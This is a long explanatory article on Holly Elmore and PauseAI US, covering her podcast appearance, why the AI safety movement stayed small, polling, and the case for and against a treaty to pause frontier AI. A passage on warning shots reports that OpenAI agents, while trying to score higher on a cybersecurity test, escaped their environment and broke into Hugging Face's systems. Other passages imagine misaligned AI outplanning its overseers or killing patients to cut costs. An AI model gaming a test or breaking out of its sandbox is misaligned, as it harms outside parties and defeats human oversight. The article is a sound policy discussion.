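# Holly Elmore of PauseAI US on the For Humanity podcast: the case for an AI pause and a public movement to win it

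## The episode, its host and its guest

*For Humanity: An AI Risk Podcast* is an American interview show about the possibility that artificial intelligence will kill everyone. Its 48th episode, "What Is The Origin Of AI Safety?", came out on 8 October 2024 and runs for an hour and nine minutes. The host, John Sherman, talks with Holly Elmore, founder and executive director of PauseAI US, a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. A trailer of just under eight minutes, titled "AI Safety's Limiting Origins", came out on 30 September. These details come from the episode listings of The AI Risk Network, which now publishes the show.

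According to the episode's description, polls find that 60 to 80% of the public opposes building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Sherman centers the conversation on why the movement to stop it is still so small despite this opposition. The episode's answer is that the movement's roots "have a lot to do with it", and Sherman and Elmore discuss the problems those roots cause today. The description doesn't name a poll, and the wide range suggests that Sherman was combining several.

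The rest of the description is weaker evidence of what they talked about. A list of topics near the end includes "Eliezer's insights on AI safety research", presumably a reference to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to start the field. They may well have discussed him, since he is hard to leave out of a conversation about the origins of AI safety. But the list looks like part of some filler for search engines, because the matching passage under episode 51, an interview about who pays for AI safety work, includes an offer to help viewers with "enhancing your well-being".

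No transcript of the episode has been found, so the following sections draw Elmore's arguments from her own writing and her other interviews. Anything credited to the episode itself is based only on its published description. A useful interview from the same year is *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024), released on 29 February by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic technological risk. (Hardware overhang is the computing power that could accumulate while training stopped.) Elmore had probably appeared on Sherman's show before, as the guest on episode 26 in spring 2024, apparently for a more general conversation about AI risk and pausing.

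### The worry behind the show

People in the field use "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which are also the ones that cost the most to train. Developers feed such a model enormous amounts of data and adjust it until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The result is a very large network of numbers whose workings nobody can fully understand. This leads to two research problems, which Sherman covered in the show's second and third episodes. Alignment is getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and interpretability is finding out how it works inside.

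The extinction worry is about companies reaching superintelligence with both problems unsolved. Such a system could outplan the people trying to supervise it, and it might be working towards something its makers never meant. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls the effort to prevent extinction from AI "AI existential safety". The term also covers other AI risks of comparable or greater moral significance.

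Many serious people reject the argument. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against treating AI as an existential threat, with Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark on the other side. LeCun has long held that engineers will build safe objectives into advanced systems as they develop them, much as they made other machines reliable. People who expect ordinary trial and error to work for AI have little reason to stop building it. Sherman firmly believes that the first serious failure could also be the last, which would be a very strong reason to stop. He devoted an episode to the debate, titled "Team Save Us vs Team Kill Us", and acknowledged that the team names were his own.

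### John Sherman and *For Humanity*

Sherman came to the subject from television news. A friend's tribute, Brockel Press' *John Sherman Literally Everyone on Earth Will Die That's What He Wrote* (2023), credits him with national Emmy and Murrow awards, a duPont-Columbia Award and a Peabody, which he won at 29. After leaving reporting, he started a company, Storyfarm, which he was still running when he launched the podcast in October 2023. The first full episode, "Please Look Up", came out on October 30.

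Unlike most podcasts about AI, Sherman's show is made for people with no technical background and covers only the risk of human extinction. He raises bias, copyright and lost jobs, if at all, only to lead into that subject. His guests have included researchers such as Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whose episode on controlling untrustworthy AI came out two weeks before Elmore's. They have also included a group of mothers, a Hollywood actor and a seventh grader.

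By the time of Elmore's appearance, the standard text under each episode read, in part, "This podcast is not journalism. But it's not opinion either." It called the show a "long form public service announcement" that strings together existing facts and underscores the "probable outcome, the end of all life on earth". Calling that outcome probable is an opinion. In an episode from September 2024, Sherman put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 75%, while his two guests, both already alarmed about AI, said 50% and 99.999%. Three people who agree on the danger would not differ that much if the facts alone determined the number.

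According to the same text, the makers of AI openly admit that their work could kill all humans "in as soon as 2 years". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did acknowledge a risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, when they signed a 22-word statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sherman links to the statement in his show notes. But it contains no date, and the show's own figure has changed. It was 2 to 10 years at the launch, 2 years within a month, and 2 to 10 again on The AI Risk Network's Apple Podcasts page for the show in 2026.

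Elmore was talking to an ally. The show notes for her episode include a call to "JOIN THE FIGHT" and help PauseAI, with links to its local organising guide and weekly online meeting. Two months later, Sherman went to Washington with Felix De Simone and Louis Berman of PauseAI to lobby House and Senate staff for AI regulation, and made an episode about the trip. In May 2025 he introduced himself on air as director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety. That title does not appear in the notes to the next episode, in which he announced a new nonprofit for communicating extinction risk.

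In March 2026 The AI Risk Network released an episode that Sherman had recorded in Brussels at PauseCon, a gathering of PauseAI volunteers. He was still asking why almost nobody had turned out despite 80% public support, and he judged that nothing the movement had tried so far was working, at least not fast enough.

### Holly Elmore before the pause

Elmore trained as an evolutionary biologist and earned her doctorate at Harvard, where she also organised for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its members devote money and careers mainly to global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation. The movement's concern with catastrophes made it an early source of people and money for AI safety, so someone involved in it could hear a lot about AI risk without working on it.

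That was roughly Elmore's position. Her own cause was animals, and she worked on wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. The field deals with how animals in nature suffer from hunger, disease, parasites and predators, and whether people could ever do anything about it. The subject is unfashionable even among people who care about animals, so her choice to work on it suggests that she is willing to hold a position most listeners find strange.

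She treats the move to AI as a continuation of her earlier commitments. In her Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, she writes that existential safety is the safety of every person and every animal, and that "it is my duty to do my part to protect sentient creatures". She also writes that after what she calls "the Pause letter", she saw something she could take on that nobody was trying.

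### The letter and the two PauseAIs

The letter was "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The pause would not have applied to existing systems or most AI research. Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed the letter, as tens of thousands of others eventually did.

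The letter failed as a direct request because no major laboratory stopped, and six months would have been very little time to solve alignment anyway. It had a larger effect on what people felt able to say in public. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* treats it as the start of a series of calls to pause AI or shut it down altogether. Later that year, governments held the first AI Safety Summit.

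In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview with a published transcript, Elmore recalls the reasons that people in AI safety had always given for not seeking popular support or regulation. They said that the public would not understand, and that politicians would think you were crazy and you would lose whatever influence you had. She says those reasons no longer applied once the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as respectable, had shifted. She thought public advocacy was now the obvious next step and expected her colleagues to agree. They were less keen than she had thought, so she "ended up ultimately doing it myself". Her account is flattering to her, but it fits the outline of her career, since nothing in her earlier work suggested she would run a protest group.

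Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023, and volunteers soon set up groups in other countries. Like Elmore's, his route into the movement was personal. In Sarah's *Joep Meindertsma on founding PauseAI and strategies for communicating AI risk*, he talks about how he discovered AI safety and what it was like emotionally to take the risk seriously. The AI and You podcast episode *Holly Elmore, AI Pause Advocate, part 1* introduces Elmore as co-founder of the global movement. It seems more accurate to say that Meindertsma founded PauseAI and that Elmore, who was organising in the United States from the same year, founded PauseAI US.

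PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own director and website, and it focuses mainly on American politics. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, a December 2025 Q&A with Elmore, gives its founding date as 2023/2024, probably because she was organising protests before she had finished incorporating the group. Elmore describes its work as educating the public and elected officials about AI risk, building local groups, and lobbying for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. In London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?*, the hosts read out the headline from the group's website, "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe."

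PauseAI and PauseAI US make similar basic demands. In April, on Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), Meindertsma discussed whether to stop until developers could be sure of continuing safely, which is also Elmore's condition. The organisations differ mostly in structure. The global PauseAI links national groups and has its own leadership, with Maxime Fournes as chief executive by January 2026, while Elmore answers only for the American organisation. Listeners could easily have missed the distinction in October 2024, because Sherman introduced her as the founder of "Pause AI US" but used the show notes to direct anyone who wanted to help to the global body's website.

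## Why Elmore thinks the AI safety movement stayed small

Sherman was puzzled that most Americans seemed to oppose building superintelligence, yet almost none were doing anything about it. Elmore mostly attributes this to the people who got to the problem first. She thinks they wrote off the public early, tried to solve the problem themselves, and became so entangled with the AI companies that hardly any of them would campaign against those companies.

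Elmore gives her fullest account of why the movement stayed small in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 episode of Doom Debates, an interview show hosted by Liron Shapira. Shapira is a member of PauseAI US and usually agrees with her, so his disagreements are worth some attention.

### How a research field came to avoid the public

Elmore traces AI safety to two overlapping groups, effective altruism and the "rationality" community that formed online around Yudkowsky's writing. Both wanted a technical solution to alignment, after which they expected everything to be fine. She remembers asking why they didn't talk to people about the danger. They told her the idea was so weird that it put people off, and that looking weird would hurt the community. She dropped the question, and admits she didn't think very hard about it at the time.

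Elmore has some sympathy for how this happened. She told The Inside View that politicians seemed out of reach, which left solving the problem technically and influencing the people building AI. But in an interview for McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), she said that people in the field unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed that work. She also suspected that the rationalists deliberately kept their circle small to avoid having too many "dumb" people in it. In her experience, many people in tech see protest as something for the political left and would find a low turnout humiliating.

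Influencing AI companies meant getting close to them. Elmore remembers people debating whether it was okay to work at the big laboratories, and some arguing that if the companies were going to build AI anyway, they had better have safety teams. She says the companies "captured the people who cared about it". She asked The Inside View's listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating each other and going to the same parties. Most technical safety researchers now work for AI companies or depend on them for access to their models. A researcher who tells a company to stop could therefore be attacking friends, a possible employer and the supplier of the models they study. Some of the pressure on Elmore has come from people who didn't necessarily disagree with her but warned that her confrontations would hurt some other organisation that needed to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

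Elmore also blames a lack of funding. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, was called Open Philanthropy until recently. Its first chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Elmore says that when she raised the idea of funding work on a pause, Open Philanthropy gave her reasons against it that made no sense, although it was willing to pay for quick studies of much stranger causes. She is hardly a neutral witness, and some of her details are doubtful. She says Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind the funder, put in $500 million or $700 million to start Anthropic, but the company's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million from all its investors together. Still, the family and career ties are real, and a campaigner seeking money to oppose Anthropic would have good reason to worry about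 them.

### What changed her mind in 2023

ChatGPT persuaded Elmore that the danger was close. If companies had achieved fluent language mainly by using more computing power, she saw no major barrier to their getting much further. Polls in April 2023 then showed what she calls "wild support" for regulating AI. She recalls that a majority of American adults favoured even the six-month pause in the open letter. When she described the gamble to people on the street, they usually asked why they would take it, and they knew more about the subject than she had expected. People in tech, she says, tend to assume that everybody wants the most powerful AI possible.

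If ordinary people had been sensible about AI all along, the field wasted a decade by avoiding the public. But if it took ChatGPT to make people sensible, avoiding them before 2022 may have done very little harm, and the mistake was to keep doing it afterwards. Elmore leans towards the first view when she says that the polls revealed attitudes the movement hadn't created. But she also suggests that ChatGPT worked as a warning shot, and she concedes that politicians would not have listened earlier. Her complaint about the years after ChatGPT seems much stronger than her complaint about the years before it.

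### What the polls measure

Elmore also used the 60 to 80% figure on Doom Debates, and said it depends on which question from PauseAI US's platform a pollster asks. So Sherman's range probably covers support for several proposals, not just opposition to building superintelligence. Elmore doesn't name the polls either, or give their wording and samples, so the figure is best treated as a campaigner's summary.

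AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right. Democrats were more likely to say "too quickly" (76%) than Republicans (54%).

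Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". The words "could" and "potentially" set a low bar, since someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably answer "somewhat". In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening them.

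Wording matters less when polls ask about the general mood. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared surveys from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Roser used only surveys of randomly chosen people because polls of panels that anyone can join can be badly wrong. One such poll had a fifth of American adults under 30 calling the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to a random sample.

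But someone can dislike AI because of jobs, or what it does to children, without having a view on superintelligence or wanting to halt AI. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This is awkward for Elmore, although a respondent who rejects "stopping AI" might still accept a halt to training more powerful models while existing ones stay in use.

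Concern about extinction has also grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the share of liberals who are concerned at 61%, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. So Elmore was right that plenty of people were already worried in 2023, when concern was about equally common in both groups.

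### Why support doesn't turn into members

People answering a poll about AI may think about it for only a few seconds. They don't have to rank it against rent or healthcare, or give up a Saturday for it. Even a question about priorities may not show how much AI matters to them compared with other issues. In AP-NORC's survey, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, but about as many said the same about protecting American workers, and nobody had to choose between the two. People also use the products they fear. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future.

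Low salience, meaning that people rarely think about an issue, could therefore explain much of Sherman's puzzle without reference to effective altruism. In a March 2026 episode from The AI Risk Network, Sherman and Philip Trippenbach, a communications strategist, looked at Google search data and found that searches linking AI with jobs, children or suicide were outnumbering those linking it with extinction. Trippenbach's explanation overlaps with Elmore's, since he also blames the AI safety world for rejecting advertising and public relations.

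Avoiding a catastrophe would also benefit people who did nothing to prevent it. One more volunteer barely changes the odds, so people are tempted to leave the work to others. The companies don't have this problem, because each has a fortune at stake. There isn't an obvious way to vote on the issue either. In AP-NORC's survey, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and those who picked a party split almost evenly.

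The movement was also young, and few causes have a mass membership so early. When Elmore spoke to Sherman, ChatGPT had been out for less than two years and she had been organising for about eighteen months.

Events since 2024 help somewhat to tell these explanations apart. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build superintelligence. Elmore and Shapira were both upset that LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, did so little to promote it. The book became a bestseller anyway. Elmore says it clearly affected Senator Bernie Sanders, and that she hears every day of people coming to PauseAI because of it. By then the message could evidently reach the public even if the old AI safety community was lukewarm. Yet Sherman was still asking in March 2026 why nobody turned up, which suggests that salience and free riding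 now matter more than the movement's origins. Elmore partly agrees, and told Shapira that some people find it too weird to oppose a new technology and need a group around them before they will speak up.

The history she gives probably explains the slow start better. The field had ten years' warning and wealthy donors, but very few people ready to organise the public when ChatGPT came out.

### What other people in the field thought had gone wrong

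Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked most of them what mistakes the field had made. Eight said it was too insular. Two of these thought the field had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, two wanted more contact with academia, and others complained about jargon or a lack of interest in social science. These answers don't strongly support Elmore, because a person could agree with all of them without wanting to start a mass movement.

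Other answers are closer to her argument. Three people said the field was too close to the AI companies, and five said the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all founded partly out of concern for safety, was probably bad. Daniel Filan made a version of Elmore's oil comparison, saying that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong. Three said the field had underestimated the public and government as routes to safety. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to a general mistrust of governments among rationalists, which is a more charitable explanation than wanting to keep the fun work.

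Pause advocacy was itself on the list of mistakes. Three people thought it was bad and one favoured a pause. There was also concern that PauseAI would put people off if it kept emphasising protest. The numbers are only a rough guide to opinion. McLean sought varied views among people who were easy to reach, interviewed nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and didn't cover every topic in every interview, so the nine who never mentioned insularity may not have disagreed. Elmore was also one of the 17, so the study isn't fully independent support for her.

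### Naming the people who join AI companies

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in a long post that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He also wrote in the post that the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's entire future. Elmore publicly responded "Sellout" and called the post "grade A cope". She told Shapira that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that she couldn't stand seeing people congratulate him. She also thinks hiring someone so well liked reassured Anthropic's other employees that they had chosen well.

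There is a reasonable case for taking such a job. If a company will build dangerous systems regardless, it is better for somebody inside to look for the dangers, and if a cautious person turns the job down, a less cautious one may take it. Good research also increasingly needs capable models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told McLean that the best work had become entirely empirical for this reason. Hubinger had also argued to Elmore for conditional commitments, in which a company promises what it will do if its models become dangerous. Even Elmore's chance to reach the public in 2023 owed a lot to OpenAI. Bernardi told McLean that the company might have done good overall, because releasing ChatGPT so widely got policymakers interested.

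Elmore replies that Anthropic has dropped two sets of those commitments and Hubinger is still there. She calls the wider argument "the Anthropic defense", because the people who use it can imagine whatever alternative makes their job look necessary. Her point that the argument easily excuses anything is fair, but whether a particular person would do more good inside depends on what they would work on and whether they would ever leave.

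Shapira objects to Elmore guessing at people's motives in public, though he doesn't mind telling them that their job is wrong. When the policy analyst Dean Ball joined OpenAI, Elmore wrote that he had really wanted to work at Anthropic. Shapira told her she didn't know that, and she agreed she was speculating. She defends the habit by arguing that the AI industry depends on the benefit of the doubt and that polite questions only get her a rehearsed story. Shapira thinks her wrong guesses give people a reason to ignore what she gets right. He seems correct about Ball at least, since the dangers of working at OpenAI are the same whether or not it was Ball's first choice.

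They also disagreed over a blog post in which Elmore asked AI company employees to imagine a future society that had paused AI and put them on trial. The trials would resemble those at Nuremberg, which punished crimes against humanity that no law had defined beforehand. She told Shapira that it would be just to imprison people who knowingly put others at such risk, though she wasn't proposing a specific law. Shapira would rather convince lawmakers to ban the work, then punish anyone who continues.

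Some of the people this approach has upset share her fears. By her account, Yudkowsky compared her shaming of employees to executing prisoners of war and said he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70%, told her he was reaching his limit after she accused him of gushing about Anthropic. Upsetting such people is awkward for someone who wants a bigger movement, and it isn't clear that the shaming has led anyone to quit.

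Shapira suggested that recruits could instead insist, before joining Anthropic, on the right to say publicly that they work there and that somebody should stop the company. Elmore said she wished people would do something like that.

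## The international pause she proposes, and the objections to it

Elmore wants governments to stop the AI companies, regardless of who works there. She told The Inside View that she wants an "indefinite global pause" on developing AI more advanced than what already exists, which in practice means pausing training runs that take significantly more resources. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, she put the line at models that cost tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Safety research and general work on hardware and software could continue. But she doesn't promise to keep those exemptions, and said PauseAI was open to restricting hardware or algorithms if necessary.

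PauseAI US now uses slightly softer wording, demanding a pause on frontier AI development "until it is safe to proceed" in its profile on the volunteering site Idealist, without the word "indefinite". The change is small, because Elmore always meant the pause to end if development became safe. Her Future of Life Institute profile includes a second condition, "representative oversight", so a company that solved alignment would still need a public body's permission to continue.

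A PauseAI US call for volunteers differs more. In it, the group seeks a treaty to prevent "smarter-than-human AI" until people know how to make it safe, along with federal and state safeguards. Read literally, such a treaty would let companies keep training bigger models until they got close to human level, which Elmore argues against elsewhere.

The limit "more advanced than what exists" also changes as new models come out. In early 2024 it meant anything beyond GPT-4. A pause that began now would leave the world with models like GPT-6 Astra, whose release Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) covered in September.

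### How the treaty would work

Elmore bases her proposal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As she describes it, the nuclear powers stop new countries from getting weapons, monitor one another and share the civilian benefits. She suspects that AI would need stronger enforcement, probably with its own agency, because it is harder to know who is training a model.

The global PauseAI has filled in many of the details. Its proposal dated 9 October, the day after Sherman's episode came out, calls for a treaty signed by every UN member (PauseAI, 2024). The treaty would ban training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took over 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, or if developers expected it to be more capable.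 An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve releases, as well as training runs for models above a much lower threshold, perhaps a billion parameters. PauseAI (2025) replaced GPT-4 in the headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems".

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Inspectors could track the chips, visit data centres and chip factories, monitor electricity use and trace the money. PauseAI also suggests rewarding whistleblowers and using chips that report how they are used. But inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out what it is being used for. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a similar international body and acknowledges how hard it would be to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

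A fixed cap on computing also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. PauseAI therefore suggests considering limits on how good chips can get and on publishing training methods. Governments would enforce the publishing limits much as they ban illegal pornography. Both kinds of limit would intrude on far more people than a halt to a few enormous training runs.

Elmore and PauseAI leave open what would happen to a state that refused. The nuclear precedent is mixed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, while North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. A treaty against something that might kill everyone probably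 needs a serious threat behind it, and people who support a pause in a poll may not have that in mind.

It is also unclear who would decide that training could resume. Under PauseAI's plan, the agency would approve each run, and if alignment proved impossible, it would never approve one above the cap. Elmore told The Inside View that she might stop campaigning if researchers could predict a model's behavior from its parameters, without running it. She refused to say how many researchers or how much money would be enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats the conditions for relaxing such limits as an open question.

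Elmore thinks an advocate can leave most of the treaty details to others. She sees her job as stating the outcome she wants, and she would be happy with a compromise such as licensing hardware if it slowed development. This is reasonable, since campaigners don't normally draft treaties. Other people have now done a good deal of the drafting. Andrea Miotti co-wrote the treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. The notes in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, include a discouraging precedent, the START nuclear treaty of 1991, which took nine years of on-and-off negotiation.

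### Why she would stop before there is proof of danger

Her argument in the two 2024 interviews goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that they don't know how to control, and nobody can tell beforehand which step will be the dangerous one.
2. If it goes wrong, the victims will include people who never agreed to the gamble.
3. Anyone who exposes others to a possible catastrophe must first show them that the chance of it is very low.
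4. No company has shown this.
5. Governments should therefore stop the companies until one does, even if none ever can.

Elmore's case for a pause doesn't depend on doom being likely. When she started, she put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 20 to 40%, and thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that alignment wouldn't be a problem. Consent matters to her as much as the odds. She says she would feel very differently if everybody on Earth considered the risk and a majority voted to take it, although she would still argue against it.

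LeCun would reject the first premise, because he expects engineers to learn to control AI as they build it. The third is weaker than it looks. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe, but they can do so through a kind of trial that regulators accept. There is no accepted test for superintelligence, so placing the burden of proof on the companies amounts to a ban until someone invents one. Elmore accepts that consequence, but someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand has little reason to.

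Some of her colleagues would rather wait for a "warning shot", a small AI disaster that makes everybody take the danger seriously. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) calls it callous to hope for one and doubts it would work. She imagines an AI that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, a family suspects murder, and by the time investigators find the cause most people have moved on. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and know what to do next.

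Something like a warning shot came in July 2026. While trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got out of their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause its own training. The cause was clear within weeks and the people in charge took it seriously, so this went much better than the events in her hospital story. But those people had thought about such risks for years, which fits her point about preparation. OpenAI also still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

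### Hardware overhang

If training stops for a few years while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers could make a sudden jump in capability when it restarts, without intermediate models to learn from. The pause could then cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. Elmore calls the risk of a jump from better algorithms the most serious technical objection to a pause.

This illustration assumes a three-year pause and a training run that costs $100 million at the start. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the cost of the same run falls by a factor of 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Three years at that rate would reduce the cost by another factor of about 23. The last row assumes that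 a pause would halve both rates.

| What improves during the pause | Same run becomes cheaper by | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 2.8 times | $35 million |
| Chips and algorithms | 64 times | $1.6 million |
| Both, at half speed | 8 times | $12.5 million |

A factor of 64 is close to outside estimates of how much more computing went into GPT-4 than GPT-3. So a company that spent its old budget on the day the pause ended might jump about one model generation, without the smaller steps in between. The pause wouldn't speed up progress overall, because without it the industry would probably have gone further in those three years, with the same improvements and more spending each year.

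Elmore replies that progress would slow. She says data centres buy most of the advanced chips, and other buyers couldn't replace that demand because "there's only so many Pixar movies." Engineers would find other jobs. She also cites AI Impacts, a research group that looked for overhangs in other technologies and found hardly any, though she admits good evidence is hard to get. Her point about chips was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because companies now need enormous numbers of them just to run existing models for customers. She has less of an answer on algorithms, and says pause legislation should provide for monitoring them too.

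The jump at the end of a pause may be the easier problem, because governments could raise the cap in small steps and give researchers time to study the intermediate models. Cheating during the pause is harder to deal with, since far more groups can find $1.6 million than $100 million. Elmore sensibly concludes that a pause needs a "cushion" and should start well before anyone is close to a dangerous model. That cushion has shrunk over the more than two years of progress since she said this.

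### If China carries on

Elmore thinks the United States should pause whatever China does. She argues that if your neighbour is building a bomb that could blow up in his face, building another one doesn't make you safer. She adds that even if China went on to destroy the world a year later, the pause would at least have given Americans that extra year.

This answer is good if the main danger is losing control of the AI, because then it hardly matters whose AI it is, but poor for somebody who thinks American companies would be more careful or who worries mostly about Chinese power. The Future of Life Institute's interviewer suggested to Elmore that an American superintelligence could prevent a Chinese one. She answered that justifications like this got the world into its present position. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the justification is wrong.

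Elmore has not been entirely consistent about whether one country should pause first. In June 2025 she wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that a unilateral pause "isn't something PauseAI advocates", though she partly disagreed that one would be bad. Yet in its proposal, PauseAI called on individual countries, especially the United States, to act "right now", while conceding that no country would hold back for long if its rivals didn't. An American pause is probably best read as an opening offer. China was the only country to mention a pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI, and Elmore, who says she is no expert on this, has heard that it may be building AI mainly to keep up.

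Other critics worry that a pause could fail even if some countries agreed to it. In Scott Alexander's summary of a 2023 debate, the researcher Nora Belrose predicts that illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would train models remotely on hardware abroad. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that China might accept a mutual pause because it is behind on chips, then use the time to catch up, unless the treaty also covered chip factories. Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. That lead is enough for a short American pause but not for one that lasts years, so Elmore's long pause depends on the treaty.

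### What a pause could cost

Many safety researchers, particularly at the AI companies, share Hubinger's view that good safety research needs capable models. Elmore finds it suspicious that this approach also makes the companies billions. She asks why anyone needs to interpret the largest models when nobody understands the small ones. She thinks that if research requires building something that might be dangerous, that could be a reason not to build it. She has similar contempt for the "surgical pause", in which companies would continue until just before the danger point and then stop to study their models, because nobody knows where that point is and a single rule-breaker could then cross it.

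Elmore is probably too quick to dismiss the objection that safety research needs capable models. Researchers could not have learned much from GPT-2 about agents escaping a test environment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on theory without models like today's and was disappointed with some of the results, which Elmore attributes partly to its small size and isolation. But researchers would still have every existing model during a pause, and the objection gets weaker with each new generation because models are now capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying.

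The exemption for safety research has a more awkward problem. The interviewer asked what would happen if regulators couldn't tell safety research apart from work that makes AI more capable. Elmore said that if the two are that hard to separate, perhaps nobody should do either. That would be a much wider pause than the one she proposes.

Another objection is that people AI could have saved might die during a pause. Elmore would accept a pause of perhaps a century, and when asked about pandemics and climate change, she replied that a rushed superintelligence is more likely to kill everyone than they are. Her reply leaves out ordinary deaths, about 60 million a year. If frontier AI would prevent 1% of them, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. A pause that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive,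 more than would be lost in 130 years of delay. But some people have told Elmore that they oppose a pause because they hope AI will cure death before they die. If they are right about what AI can do, a year's delay would mean nearly 60 million more deaths, and the same reduction in risk would justify a pause of only about 16 months. Narrow medical AI could continue during a pause, which helps her case somewhat.

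A pause might also never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this risk is small because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. Elmore is less sure, and told The Inside View that people have sometimes abandoned an important technology for decades for more or less random reasons. She would accept a permanent halt if nobody found a safe way forward.

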